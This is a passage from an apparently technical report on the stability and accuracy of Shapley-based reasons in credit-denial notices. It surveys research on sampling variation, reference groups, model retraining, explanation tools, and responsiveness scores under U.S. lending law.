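*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) proposes ranking factors by their responsiveness score, the share of a factor's possible changes that would lead to approval. In the paper's example, a 24-year-old applicant has three loans and no guarantor. Cutting the loans to two or none would lead to approval, but cutting them to one would not, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor always leads to approval and scores 1, while age can't be changed and scores 0. The score treats every possible change as equally likely, although some are much harder to make than others.

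If the applicant in the joint-effects example were 3.5 above the threshold, this ranking would put history and utilisation on the notice instead of delinquency and inquiries, because correcting either history or utilisation alone would secure approval. Correcting only delinquency or only inquiries would not, so both reasons on the Shapley notice would be what Cheon and colleagues call "reasons without recourse". If the applicant were 5 above the threshold, all four factors would score zero, even though correcting delinquency and inquiries together would secure approval. Cheon and colleagues suggest warning applicants when only a combination of changes would work.

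When no change an applicant could make would reverse the denial, they suggest withholding the explanation and notifying the model's developers or regulators. A U.S. lender couldn't withhold the explanation, because the ECOA entitles every denied applicant to specific reasons. Barocas and colleagues point out that factors a person can't change may be the most important ones to disclose, since a decision based on them may be discriminatory. Responsiveness scores are therefore better suited to advice that accompanies the principal reasons than to choosing those reasons.

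### Whether to disclose amounts

Barocas and colleagues object that choosing what to disclose gives lenders power over applicants, which lenders could use in their own interest. At a minimum, they want the law to require lenders to disclose how they generate their explanations. If lenders also disclosed how much each factor counted, applicants could tell a dominant reason from a trivial one and see when the fourth and fifth factors nearly tied.

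The main objection is that people would misread the amounts. An applicant told that utilisation contributed 2 would probably expect to gain 2 by lowering it, but in the examples above the gain could be 4 or nothing. In the case from Sudjianto and Burakov, the same late payments contributed 1.87 or 0.61 depending on the reference, so an amount means little unless the lender also describes the reference. Percentages might be easier to understand than log-odds, but 1.87 is 106% of that applicant's total gap, because other factors worked in the applicant's favour.

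Lenders also worry about revealing their models. Barocas and colleagues warn that applicants given many alternative explanations, or a tool for trying out changes, could learn enough to reconstruct the model. A single notice with four rounded amounts would reveal much less. But if a scorecard lender used a fixed reference and disclosed exact amounts, each amount would be the difference in points between two answers, and someone who collected enough notices could work out much of the scorecard.

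A more modest option is to disclose near-ties without amounts. A lender could add the fifth factor to its ECOA list and state that the fourth and fifth counted about equally. The applicant would have no number to misinterpret, and the lender would reveal little about its model. The lender would still have to define a near-tie, and a small change in the model could change whether a factor qualifies. In the invented example in the first section, the fourth factor has 17 points and the fifth has 16, so a margin of 1 point would include the fifth factor but would leave it out if it fell to 15.9.

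## Experiments that keep the model fixed

A lender can keep the same model, attribution method and grouping of factors and still get two different lists of reasons for the same applicant by running the calculation twice. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the same explanation software five times on applicant 187 in a German credit dataset, who had a 94% chance of being a bad risk according to their model. No two runs produced the same top three features. Savings, checking account status, loan amount and credit history each made the top three in three of the five runs. The number of existing loans ranked second in one run and eleventh in another.

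Applicant 187 is an extreme case. For the median applicant in the same data, the same three features made the top three in at least four of the five runs.

### Where the variation comes from

The Shapley formula has no random element, but with ten inputs and a reference group of 36,000 past borrowers, a full calculation takes about 37 million model runs per applicant. Most general-purpose software therefore uses a random sample of the reference group, often 100 records. If there are many inputs, it also uses only a sample of the possible combinations of the applicant's values and the reference values. Unless the lender fixes both samples, they change each time the calculation is repeated, and the contributions shift slightly.

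In *Shaping Up SHAP*, Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues (2023) traced the second kind of variation in Kernel SHAP, a popular version that works with any model. Kernel SHAP starts with the mixtures that take only one value from the applicant, or all but one, then uses those that take two, or all but two. With 15 inputs and a budget of 1,200 mixtures, it covers all 240 in these two layers, then picks the other 960 at random from the more than 32,000 that remain. Kelodjou and colleagues suggest filling the layers in order and setting the budget so that the last one is complete. A budget of 240 would then use the same mixtures every time. The result is repeatable, but it is still an approximation and can change if the reference records do.

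Exact tree methods have neither problem. TreeSHAP doesn't sample mixtures, so a fixed model and a fixed reference group give the same contributions on every run. *Leaf Values as Coordinates* (2026) describes another exact method for boosted trees, which explains the difference between two records by subtraction. Its largest error in 2,060 tests was about six quadrillionths, from computer rounding.

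Lenders that use other kinds of models can often avoid sampling mixtures too, by grouping inputs first. With the six factors in Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, running every mixture takes 64 model runs per reference record, or 3,200 for a group of 50 records.

### Three ways to measure a change

Hwang and colleagues compared pairs of runs using three measures:

- **Euclidean distance** measures changes in the amounts. It is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the two runs' contributions.
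- **Top-three Jaccard distance** measures changes in membership. It is 1 minus the number of features in both top threes divided by the number in either.
- **Rank-biased overlap** compares the top one, the top two, the top three and so on, and gives more weight to agreement near the top. Subtracting it from 1 gives a distance.

Suppose four factors add 0.100, 0.060, 0.050 and 0.049 to an applicant's predicted chance of default. The table shows how three possible changes in a second run would affect each measure.

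| Change in the second run | Euclidean distance | Top-three Jaccard distance | 1 − rank-biased overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Third and fourth factors swap amounts | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| First and second factors swap amounts | 0.057 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Every amount doubles | 0.136 | 0 | 0 |

If the notice listed three reasons, only the first change would alter which reasons appear, yet that change has by far the smallest Euclidean distance.

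To judge whether a distance was large, Hwang and colleagues set a baseline for each measure using randomly generated explanations. They generated the amounts by dividing a total of 0.4 at random among the features, with most of it going to about a third of them. They generated the ranks by repeatedly shuffling a common order, so that rankings that reversed more pairs were less likely. They tried several settings for each and used the lowest typical distance as the baseline.

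### How often the top reasons changed

The study used two credit datasets, German Credit (988 applicants and 16 features) and Give Me Some Credit (45,000 borrowers and 10 features), as well as one on income and one on diabetes. Hwang and colleagues trained five types of model: a decision tree, a random forest, boosted trees and two neural networks. They explained each test record five times, which gave ten pairs of runs to compare, and used 100 reference records each time. They chose these records in four ways:

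- Random sampling
- PredStrat, which takes equal numbers from each fifth of the predicted risk range
- CTE, which looks for a small set that closely resembles the full data
- K-Means, which replaces the data with 100 typical profiles

On Give Me Some Credit, for amounts, the share of comparisons that exceeded the baseline was 0% after rounding for every model. For membership of the top three, the share ranged from 10% to 65% across the models and the first three sampling methods. Random sampling never went above 49%, so the worst result came from one of the methods designed to choose records more carefully.

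The contrast between 0% and 65% is partly due to the baselines. With the study's settings, its formula gives a baseline for amounts of about 0.125 on these data. Two runs exceed that only if they differ by more than 12.5 percentage points of default risk on one feature, or by somewhat less on several, yet only 6.7% of the borrowers became seriously delinquent. The baseline for the top three is so low that replacing a single feature exceeds it, so the 10% to 65% is how often two runs had different top threes, which is useful to know even without a baseline.

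The leading feature also changed, though much more often in one dataset than in the others. These results are for the FT-Transformer, the more complex of the two neural networks.

| Dataset | Sampling | Pairs of runs with different leaders | People whose leader changed at least once in five runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German Credit | Random | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| German Credit | CTE | 4.9% | 10.1% |
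| Diabetes | Random | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| Diabetes | CTE | 7.3% | 15.2% |
| Give Me Some Credit | Random | 42.9% | 67.7% |
| Give Me Some Credit | CTE | 32.0% | 62.0% |

The Give Me Some Credit dataset has only ten features, so the software could try all 1,024 combinations of features, and the variation must have come from the choice of reference records. With random sampling and the same network, the top three changed in 49% of comparisons with 100 reference records, but only 19% with 1,600.

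Hwang and colleagues describe 100 records as a realistic number to use, since one run on 9,000 people took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor. But that is only about ten seconds per person. If the time rises in proportion to the number of records, using 1,600 would take less than three minutes per person, and a lender has up to 30 days to send a notice.

On German Credit, the neural networks' top-three lists changed in roughly 9% to 13% of comparisons even when Hwang and colleagues used every training record as a reference. The lists changed because the software was still sampling from the 65,536 mixtures that the dataset's 16 features can form.

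Longer lists were less stable on German Credit. For the FT-Transformer, averaged over the four sampling methods, the top two changed in 14% of comparisons, the top three in 26%, the top four in 36% and the top five in 46%. The usual four-reason notice would therefore change more often than the study's top-three results suggest, at least on these data.

Confident predictions did not always have stable explanations. On Give Me Some Credit, several models' rankings varied more when the predicted chance of default was below 10% or above 90% than when it was close to 50%. Since few borrowers in the dataset had serious trouble repaying, most of the confident predictions were probably for people expected to repay, who wouldn't receive a denial notice.

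For the same reason, these percentages don't estimate how many notices would change. Hwang and colleagues included people whom a lender would approve, and they ranked features by the size of their contribution, whether it raised or lowered the risk. They also didn't group related inputs, so replacing one measure of late payment with another counted as a change even though a notice might give the same reason for both. To treat all the models alike, they used sampling even for the tree models, for which a lender could use TreeSHAP.

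A lender can make a sampled explanation repeatable by saving the random seed, the number that determines the software's random choices. A different seed might still have produced a different list of reasons.

### Checking whether noise could have changed the list

Goldwasser and Hooker (2024) had already developed two tests for checking a sampled ranking, in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*. A sampled contribution is an average of many random draws, and the spread of those draws shows how far off the average is likely to be. The first test starts with the top feature and works down the list, stopping when a feature's lead over those below it could be due to chance. The second takes a fixed number of top-ranked features, such as four, and checks whether each is clearly ahead of every feature left out.

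The first test suits the FCRA's ordered list of key factors, and the second suits the ECOA's unordered list of principal reasons.

Goldwasser and Hooker tried the tests on neural networks trained on five datasets, explaining each of 30 records per dataset 50 times. On German Credit, with a permitted error rate of 5%, more than a quarter of the people didn't have even their top feature confirmed. The median number of confirmed ranks was one, and only two at a permitted error rate of 20%. An unconfirmed ranking may still be correct, so this result doesn't conflict with the fairly stable top features that Hwang and colleagues later found on the same data. Errors in the confirmed rankings stayed within the permitted rate across all the datasets.

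The tests also give an estimate of how much more sampling a near-tie needs. For two factors with the same number of draws, the number needed for each is approximately

n = (z / gap)² × (s₁² + s₂²)

Here, *gap* is the difference between the two contributions, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of their individual draws, and z is 1.96 for a 5% error rate. In the invented example from the first section, the fourth factor contributed 17 and the fifth 16. If the standard deviation of each factor's draws were 10, the lender would need about 768 draws per factor to tell which contribution was larger. With a gap of 2, it would need about 192. If the contributions were exactly equal, more draws would not help to rank them.

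Goldwasser and Hooker used this formula in StableSHAP, a program that keeps sampling until it confirms the ranking or reaches its sampling limit. It concentrates its sampling on features near the top that have close scores. In one case, it used only the initial 100 draws for a feature whose score was far ahead. If the program reaches its limit without separating the fourth and fifth factors, the lender could treat them as a near-tie and list both on the ECOA notice.

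*Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification* (2025) extends the idea with methods that look for the top few contributions without estimating all of them precisely. These methods use related samples for the features they compare. In the paper's experiments, a method's accuracy at estimating every contribution did not reliably predict how well it found the top few, so a lender should test directly how well its software finds them.

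*Selective Inference for Shapley-Based Feature Selection in Nonlinear Regression Models* (2026) deals with noise in the data rather than in the calculation. It tests whether a feature that looks important in one dataset has a real effect in the wider population. The test could help a lender choose a model's inputs, but it doesn't check the reasons for an individual denial.

### Changing the reference group

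A ranking can pass all these tests and still depend on the reference group. K-Means sampling was the most repeatable method, with top threes that hardly changed between runs. Hwang and colleagues also compared each sampled explanation with one that used the whole training set as the reference. For the decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three differed from the full-data version in 89% of the K-Means explanations, compared with 16% for CTE and 6% for random sampling. Hwang and colleagues don't call this simply an error, because a set of typical profiles is a different reference group and so has different Shapley values.

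In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, replacing a reference group of randomly chosen borderline approvals with those most similar to each applicant changed the leading reason for 32% of the denials. They calculated the contributions exactly, so the software's choice of mixtures could not have affected the result. They credit the use of similar applicants to Sudjianto's working manuscript *Evidence-based adverse action reasons for gradient-boosted credit models*, dated 22 September 2026.

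By comparison, replacing the fitted model with the simulation's true risk formula, while keeping the same reference records, changed the leading reason in only about 7% of cases.

The overall totals moved much less because many of the individual changes cancelled out. For example, 11% of applicants had their top reason switch from late payments to revolving credit, but 5% switched the other way. The share of denials led by late payments fell from 57% to 51%, and the share led by revolving credit rose from 26% to 33%, so a lender that monitored only these totals would see a modest shift.

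The applicants whose reason switched from late payments to revolving credit averaged 1.22 accounts at least 30 days past due, compared with 0.61 in the random reference group chosen for them and 1.02 in the similar group. The similar group also used less of its available credit, 38% compared with 53%. When the reference group's late payments are close to the applicant's, late payments explain less of the difference in scores and card use explains more.

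### Explaining one model with another

A lender can also change the reasons by calculating them from a different model. Some lenders have considered explaining a complex model with a simpler one, called a proxy. McBurnett, Turner and colleagues tested this in *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability*, a 2021 paper from Equifax. They used a neural network that predicted whether people would fall at least 120 days behind on a loan. Their proxy was a logistic regression, the type of model behind many scorecards, with the same 30 inputs. For both models, they ranked each person's inputs by how many points the person had lost on each one compared with the maximum.

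The two models' reasons differed in content or order for 95% of the consumers. For one person, the network's leading reason was the number of debts in collection, while the proxy's was bank card utilisation, which wasn't among the network's top four. That person might pay down a card and see little improvement in the score the lender used.

The 95% figure doesn't separate lists with different reasons from lists with the same reasons in a different order. Some of the differences in content might also disappear once a lender groups related inputs. McBurnett and colleagues say a third consumer's two lists had no reasons in common. But the network's first reason was the number of times the person had been 30 days late, and the proxy's was the number of accounts 60 days late. A notice that used one reason for all late payments would have given the same first reason with either model.

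The proxy's scores also matched the network's poorly. Among people the network scored at 400, on a scale of up to 999, the proxy's scores ranged from 348 to 563. McBurnett and colleagues seem to have trained the proxy to predict missed payments, not to imitate the network, and one trained on the network's scores might have matched them better. All six researchers also had a commercial interest in the result, because they worked for Equifax and the network was an Equifax product, NeuroDecision, which supplies reason codes directly.

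## Experiments that change the model or the scoring context

Retraining a model can change the ranking of its inputs far more than rerunning the explanation of one model. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, independent researchers Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads measured both effects on a medical dataset with 30 inputs. When they explained the same neural network 20 times with different random reference samples, 11% of the 435 pairs of inputs changed order more than a tenth of the time. When they trained 20 networks from different random starting points, 87% of pairs changed order that often.

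Their main result, published in May 2026, is a theorem about three properties that a lender might want from a ranking:

- A faithful ranking puts one input above another whenever the model gives it a larger contribution.
- A stable ranking stays the same whichever model the training process happens to produce.
- A complete ranking puts every pair of inputs in order, without ties.

Suppose two models are equally good, but income contributes more than the debt-to-income ratio in model A and less in model B. A complete ranking has to put one of these features above the other, and a stable ranking has to keep the same order for both models. Either order is unfaithful to one of the models, so no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when equally good models disagree like this.

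An American lender can most easily give up stability, because the law requires the reasons to be true of the model in use but not to stay the same across models. The lender can also give up completeness in the ECOA list, where tied reasons can appear in any order.

### How correlated inputs trade places

The proof takes only a few lines, and most of the paper is about when models disagree in this way. In boosted trees, the process has five steps.

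1. Two correlated inputs, such as income and the debt ratio, can do much of the same predictive work.
2. The first tree splits on whichever input looks slightly more useful. Training often uses a random part of the data for each tree, so chance can decide a close contest.
3. That split uses up much of the information the two inputs share. If their correlation is ρ, only 1 − ρ² of the other input's variance is new.
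4. Each later tree corrects the errors of the trees before it, and the winner of the first contest keeps its advantage.
5. With a different random seed, the other input can win. The two models may predict equally well.

The companion paper *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) focuses on this mechanism. In theory, the favoured input should contribute 1/(1 − ρ²) times as much as the other, or about 5.3 times as much at a correlation (ρ) of 0.9, but this is an overestimate. When Caraker and colleagues counted how often real boosted-tree models split on each input, the ratio at that correlation was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth. Random forests train their trees independently, so no input gains a lasting advantage.

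Correlated inputs trade places in the ranking only if they are also about equally useful. In a simulated credit dataset, income and the debt ratio had a correlation of 0.99 and traded places 8% of the time. Income and credit score had a correlation of 0.98 but never traded places, because one was clearly more useful. On 32,581 real loans from the online lender Lending Club, all three pairs of correlated inputs kept their order. The choice between income and the debt ratio would be a coin flip, as Caraker and colleagues describe it, only if the two were perfectly interchangeable.

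They also surveyed 77 public datasets, training 20 models on each. In 68% of the datasets, at least one pair of correlated inputs was ranked in its less common order by more than 10% of the models. In a credit model, the two inputs might well share a reason code, in which case reversing them would not change the reasons given.

### Averaging over many models

The proposed remedy, called DASH, is to train 25 or more models with different random seeds, calculate the contributions in each and average them. Inputs that remain too close to separate count as tied. The lender's own scoring model doesn't change. In a simulation with ten inputs, averaging 25 models reduced the rate at which related inputs traded places from 16–19% to 3–4%. Averaging worked less well on some real data, such as a set of Taiwanese credit-card records in which the bills from two neighbouring months still changed order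 16% of the time.

Near-ties need more models. To keep the chance of averaging two inputs into the wrong order at 5%, the lender needs approximately

M = 2.71 × (s / gap)²

models, where *gap* is the average difference between the two contributions and *s* is the standard deviation of that difference from one model to another. If the 1-point gap between the invented applicant's fourth and fifth factors typically varied by 5 between models, the lender would need 68 models. With a gap of 2, it would need 17.

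The average describes such models in general and may not match what the lender's model did. Caraker and colleagues suggest telling an applicant that "income and debt-to-income ratio are jointly the primary risk factors". But if the model that scored the applicant relied heavily on income and hardly used the ratio, that statement would be wrong under Regulation B. The method as they define it also averages absolute contributions over many people, whereas a notice needs one applicant's signed contributions.

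A lender could solve the first problem by basing its decisions on the average score of all 25 models. If the same reference is used throughout, the Shapley values of the average score equal the average of the models' Shapley values, so the averaged reasons would be faithful to the system in use. *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) reports that explanations from combined models of this kind agree with each other more than explanations from single models do. The lender would have to maintain 25 models instead of one, and its next batch, trained on newer data, could still rank some factors differently.

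### Fifty rounds of retraining

Caraker and colleagues also simulated repeated retraining. They created artificial data with a correlation of 0.9 between related inputs, then trained a model 50 times, adding 5% noise to the data each round. They compared the rankings, apparently with the one from the first round, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists have the same order, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

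| Round | Rank correlation | Total changes of order so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 92 |
| 20 | 0.34 | 161 |
| 31 | 0.18 | 193 |
| 50 | 0.42 | 207 |

They attribute the partial recovery after round 31 to the noise levelling off.

A lender's retraining is unlikely to be this destructive. If the 5% refers to each input's standard deviation and the noise is independent from round to round, the noise would add up to about 28% of that standard deviation by round 31. A lender normally refits its model to newer records, not to increasingly corrupted copies of the old ones. Its applicants do change, for instance in a recession, but some inputs shift much more than others and some shifts reverse. A lender that retrained once a year would also take about 30 years to reach round 31.

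A correlation of 0.9 is realistic for some credit inputs. The monthly bills in the Taiwanese data had correlations of up to 0.95, but a lender would probably give them all the same reason code, so swaps between them wouldn't affect the notice. In the Lending Club data, the highest correlation was 0.86, between a borrower's age and the length of their credit history, and the next highest was 0.58. The experiment is a good reason not to assume that a ranking from many versions ago still holds, but 0.18 is not an estimate of the effect of a lender's next update.

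### One hundred models of the same cardholders

Rankings were much more stable in a test on real credit data. In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, Lin and Wang (2025) trained 100 boosted-tree models to predict default among 30,000 Taiwanese cardholders, using records from 2005. The models differed only in their random seeds. Lin and Wang turned each repayment status into a separate yes-or-no input, which gave them 79 inputs, and ranked these by total absolute contribution across all the accounts they explained.

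The table covers the five inputs with the highest average ranks. Its last column adds up the published counts for first to fourth place.

| Input | Rank across the 100 models | Models with it in the top four |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Credit limit | 1st in 96, 2nd in 4 | 100 |
| Two months late in September | 1st in 4, 2nd in 93, 3rd in 3 | 100 |
| September bill | 3rd in 56, 4th in 39, 5th in 5 | 95 |
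| Payment made in September | 3rd in 29, 4th in 49, 5th to 7th in 22 | 78 |
| Payment made in August | 4th in 5, 5th in 46, 6th to 9th in 49 | 5 |

The two leading inputs hardly changed rank, but the September payment fell out of the top four, the usual cut-off for a notice, in 22 of the 100 models. Further down, the input for carrying a card balance in August had 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st.

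Changes around 30th place can still affect a notice that lists only four reasons, because this ranking covers the whole group of cardholders, and an input in the middle of it can be near the top for one person. Only 322 of the 30,000 accounts were three months late in September, so that input can't add much to a total over everyone, but it could easily be a principal reason for one of those 322 people. If so, that person's notice depends on a part of the ranking that varies a lot from model to model. Lin and Wang warn against relying on a highly ranked but unstable input in explanations to customers.

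The bottom of the list was very stable. An eight-month delay in April ranked last in every model, but only two accounts had one, so the models may never have used that input. If they didn't, the sorting software could have put it last every time. Lin and Wang's overall measure of agreement, 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1, gives as much weight to inputs like this as to those at the top.

### Equally accurate models

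Lin and Wang's models were almost equally accurate. When comparing a random defaulter with a random non-defaulter, they rated the defaulter as riskier between 77.4% and 78.1% of the time. Researchers call a group of models with nearly equal performance a Rashomon set. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a research review, notes that such models often give conflicting contributions for the inputs. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) gives an example with four credit inputs: history, inquiries, delinquencies and utilisation. Several accurate models gave these inputs different weights and sometimes ranked them in a different order.

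Simple arithmetic can produce such a disagreement. Suppose two inputs count late payments over slightly different periods and match for nearly everyone. Model A adds 2 points of risk for each late payment in the first count, model B adds 2 for each in the second, and model C adds 1 for each in the first and 1 for each in the second. All three give almost everyone the same score. The table shows each input's contribution to the score for an applicant with three late payments on both counts, compared with a reference applicant who has none.

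| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late payments, first count | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Late payments, second count | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Short credit history | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Late payments as one factor | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If the lender ranks the inputs separately, short credit history ranks first in model C and late payments rank first in the other two models. The order is the same in all three models if the lender treats late payments as one factor. *Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* (2021) includes a worked example in which grouping dependent inputs greatly reduced the differences between two models' individual explanations.

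Grouping keeps the reasons faithful to the model that made the decision, unlike averaging over 25 models. Grouping can't help when correlated factors, such as card utilisation and late payments, need different sentences.

Switching to another type of model may change the ranking more than changing the random seed does. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) provides some evidence from outside credit. It compares several types of model with 47 inputs. Two boosted-tree models with different seeds usually shared at least four of their top five inputs. Two models of different types shared about three on average, and some pairs shared only one.

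The freight study also shows that judging stability by the whole list can be misleading. A linear model had the most stable ranking of all 47 inputs, with an average rank correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.76 to 0.79 for the tree models. But the tree models had the most stable top fives. Most of their instability was among inputs that contributed almost nothing and would never appear on a notice.

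### The same model on later borrowers

A lender's customers can also change while its model stays the same. Tiwari (2026), in *CredWise*, trained one boosted-tree model on Lending Club loans from 2007 to 2016, then explained its predictions for 169,300 loans from 2017 and 56,311 from 2018. The average rankings of the inputs for the two years had a correlation of 0.996, and the top five inputs were the same. The borrowers had changed somewhat between the two years, with the default rate falling from 23% to 16% and card utilisation moving noticeably further from its distribution in the training data.

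This test couldn't have detected a change in any individual's reasons, because with the model and the reference fixed, a person with the same record gets the same contributions in both years. It does show that the shift in borrowers was too small to change which inputs mattered most on average. The data also include only loans that Lending Club made, so the comparison had no rejected applicants.

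The reasons for a denial can change when a lender updates its reference group to reflect a new population, as they can when it moves the approval threshold. If this year's approved customers use more of their card limits than last year's did, utilisation counts less against the same applicant, and a past-due payment may outrank it.

### Stable averages, different notices

Lin and Wang's ranks and Tiwari's correlation both describe average importance over many people, and an average can stay the same while every notice changes. For example, two denied applicants might have the same three leading reasons, with one line left on each notice. The table shows what the next two factors contribute before and after a model update.

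| | Applicant A, old model | Applicant B, old model | Average, old model | Applicant A, new model | Applicant B, new model | Average, new model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inquiries | 20 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| New accounts | 12 | 14 | 13 | 12 | 14 | 13 |
| Fourth reason | Inquiries | New accounts | Inquiries | New accounts | Inquiries | Inquiries |

A lender that monitored only the averages would find a rank correlation of 1 between the old and new models, even though the new model would give both applicants a different fourth reason than the old one did.

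The average ranking can also change when no applicant's ranking does. Suppose inquiries contribute 20 for applicant A and 2 for applicant B, while new accounts contribute 2 and 21. New accounts lead on average, 11.5 to 11. If an update lowered B's figure for new accounts from 21 to 19, inquiries would lead on average, 11 to 10.5, but inquiries would still rank first for A and new accounts would still rank first for B.

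Caraker and colleagues argue that individual rankings are, on average, at least as unstable as the overall ranking, because averaging over people removes some of the noise. Their argument assumes that averaging leaves the gap between two inputs unchanged. That assumption fails in the second example, where each applicant has a gap of 18 or 19 points but the averages are only half a point apart. A lender therefore can't infer how stable its notices are from whether the average ranking is stable. It has to compare the reasons for the same applicants under both models.

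### What happens to individual reasons

Few published experiments compare denial reasons across models. In the most direct one, Caraker and colleagues simulated a lender. The top reason depended on the model for 43.2% of the 6,602 denied applicants, and the top two were unstable for 71.8%. Five of the model's eight inputs were kinds of income: salary, bonus, overtime, commission and equity. The most common swap, between salary and bonus, affected 10.8% of denied applicants and would disappear if the lender used one code for income. Caraker and colleagues don't report how many changes would remain if the income inputs shared a code.

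They report that averaging the models made every applicant's top reason stable, but the experiment seems to have had only 25 models in total. Averaging all of them produces one ranking, with nothing to compare it with. A better test would be to train a second batch of 25 and check whether its average gave the same reasons.

Reasons changed much less when Sudjianto and Burakov replaced their fitted model with the true risk formula. About 7% of the leading reasons changed, and the lists of the top two factors overlapped by 94%. Their grouping of inputs into six broad factors probably explains part of the difference from 43.2%, but the simulation that produced that figure also had 25 models that could disagree about each applicant, while theirs had only two. Two successive versions of a real model might differ more than the fitted model and the true formula did, because both versions would contain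 errors.

McBurnett and colleagues' test at Equifax used real consumers, but its second model was a simpler proxy rather than a later version of the first. There appear to be no published figures on how often a four-reason list changes between successive versions of a lender's credit model or of a fraud model.

Fraud models could well be less stable, because fraud is rare and gives a model few examples to learn from. Caraker and colleagues tested the effect of rarity on artificial data with 20 pairs of inputs, each pair having a correlation of 0.8. Seven pairs were unstable when the two outcomes were equally common, and all 20 were unstable when one outcome was five times as common as the other. In a second test, with correlations of 0.9, deleting 10% of the values at random raised the number of unstable pairs from 12 to 20. Both effects may be smaller in models whose inputs are less correlated.

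## Tests of whether the stated reasons explain the decision and help the applicant

Reasons can be perfectly stable and still usually be wrong, as they would be if software gave every denied applicant the same four. To check whether reasons are right, researchers have to compare them with something other than another ranking, such as what happens to the decision when a stated factor changes.

### FinRegLab's tests of commercial tools

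*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of explanation tools that technology companies were offering to lenders. FinRegLab ran the project with Blattner and Spiess, both then at Stanford, and published the first results in April 2022. The team knew of no other independent public evaluation of such tools under consumer lending rules. No newer evaluation seems to have appeared, so the latest results describe the tools as they were in 2022 and 2023.

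The team trained its models on credit bureau records of people who applied for a credit card in 2011 and 2012. A logistic regression and a small neural network used 44 inputs each, while a boosted-tree model and a larger neural network used 652. The team treated anyone with a predicted chance of default above 10% as denied. Five companies then named the four inputs behind each of 3,000 denials, and the team did the same with four open-source tools, which made nine sets of reasons.

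Six of the nine tools used SHAP. The other three used LIME, which fits a simple model to the complex model's outputs for slightly altered copies of the applicant's record. Four of the SHAP tools ranked inputs by how much they raised the predicted risk, and the other two ranked them by how much they changed it in either direction.

Nobody knew the true reasons, so the team used two indirect tests:

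- **Nearest neighbours.** For each denied applicant, the team found another person with similar values for the four named inputs. If those inputs explain the denial, the model should usually reject the neighbour too.
- **Perturbation.** The team changed the four named inputs, in the applicant's favour where possible, and measured how far the predicted risk fell. It then did the same with four random inputs and with the four inputs most closely correlated with the named ones.

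The table shows the average results for the two complex models.

| How the inputs were chosen | Neighbours approved | Change in predicted risk | Applicants who would now be approved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SHAP, ranked by harm | 4% | −4 points | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | +1 point | 3% |
| At random | 33% | 0 | 2% |

The SHAP tools that ranked inputs by harm clearly picked ones connected to the denials, and changing those inputs always lowered the risk more than changing their closest correlates did. With the SHAP tools that ranked by absolute size, the model approved up to 24% of the neighbours. LIME was hardly better than chance on the complex models, but it did much better on the logistic regression, where changing the inputs it picked lowered the risk by 12 points, compared with 7 for SHAP ranked by harm.

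The neighbour test is easier to pass because two people who match on four inputs probably resemble each other in many other ways, and some of those similarities may be the real cause of the second denial. The perturbation test leaves the other 648 inputs unchanged, which helps explain why even the best tool got only 15% of applicants approved. Neither test can show that the fourth named input mattered more than the fifth.

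In a later policy paper, *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), FinRegLab concluded that some tools give reliable information but none was best at every regulatory task. Lenders, advocates and other specialists were still debating whether explanations calculated after the fact were reliable enough for compliance.

### How far the tools agreed

Even the better tools often gave different reasons for the same denial. Two SHAP tools that ranked by harm shared an average of 1.79 out of four inputs on the complex models and 2.38 on the logistic regression. Pairs of LIME tools shared only 0.31 and 1.14, respectively.

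Blattner and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement between the good tools on complex models comes from very similar inputs, such as separate counts of mortgage payments 30, 60 and 90 days late. Their detailed figures only partly support this. When they sorted the inputs into 14 categories, such as utilisation, loan balance and age of account, agreement between the SHAP tools that ranked by harm rose from 1.79 to 2.25. It reached 3.10 only when they used four categories based on the type of loan, and a category such as "credit cards" would be too vague to serve as a reason. They couldn't compare finished reason codes because the credit bureau required them to hide the names of some inputs from the companies.

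The team also compared the reasons for the same applicants across models. With SHAP ranked by harm, the boosted-tree model and the larger neural network shared 30% of their reasons, or about 1.2 out of four, though each list could still be accurate for its own model.

### Whether a single change would lead to approval

FinRegLab also asked the companies for a small set of changes, ideally no more than four, that would get each applicant approved within a year. For the logistic regression, the companies proposed an average of 8 changes, which would have got 80% of applicants approved. For the boosted-tree model, they proposed an average of 62, and only 36% would have been approved. One tool reached 98%, but with an average of 235 changes per person. About a quarter of the changes proposed for the boosted-tree model were larger than any the team had observed over a year. Some applicants were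 so far from the threshold that they may have had no realistic way to get approved.

This advice had little in common with the reasons. For the boosted-tree model, a company's four reasons and its suggested changes typically shared one input, and for 37% of applicants they shared none.

Cheon and colleagues tested whether changing the factor named in a stated reason could lead to approval. They used their responsiveness score, which is the share of possible changes to a factor that would reverse the denial.

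1. The researchers write down which changes are possible. A count of late payments must be a whole number, for instance, and a person whose credit history grows by two years also gets two years older.
2. They list every record the applicant could have after changing one feature, including any knock-on effects.
3. They run the model on each of these records and calculate the share it approves.

If there are too many possible records to check, the software takes a random sample. When none of 500 sampled records leads to approval, the share of all possible records that would lead to approval is very likely below about 1%.

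Cheon and colleagues applied this to three public credit datasets. For each denied person, they took the four features with the highest SHAP scores, as a lender might for a notice, and checked whether changing any one of them could lead to approval. The last column below is calculated from their published figures and leaves out people whom no single change would have helped get approved.

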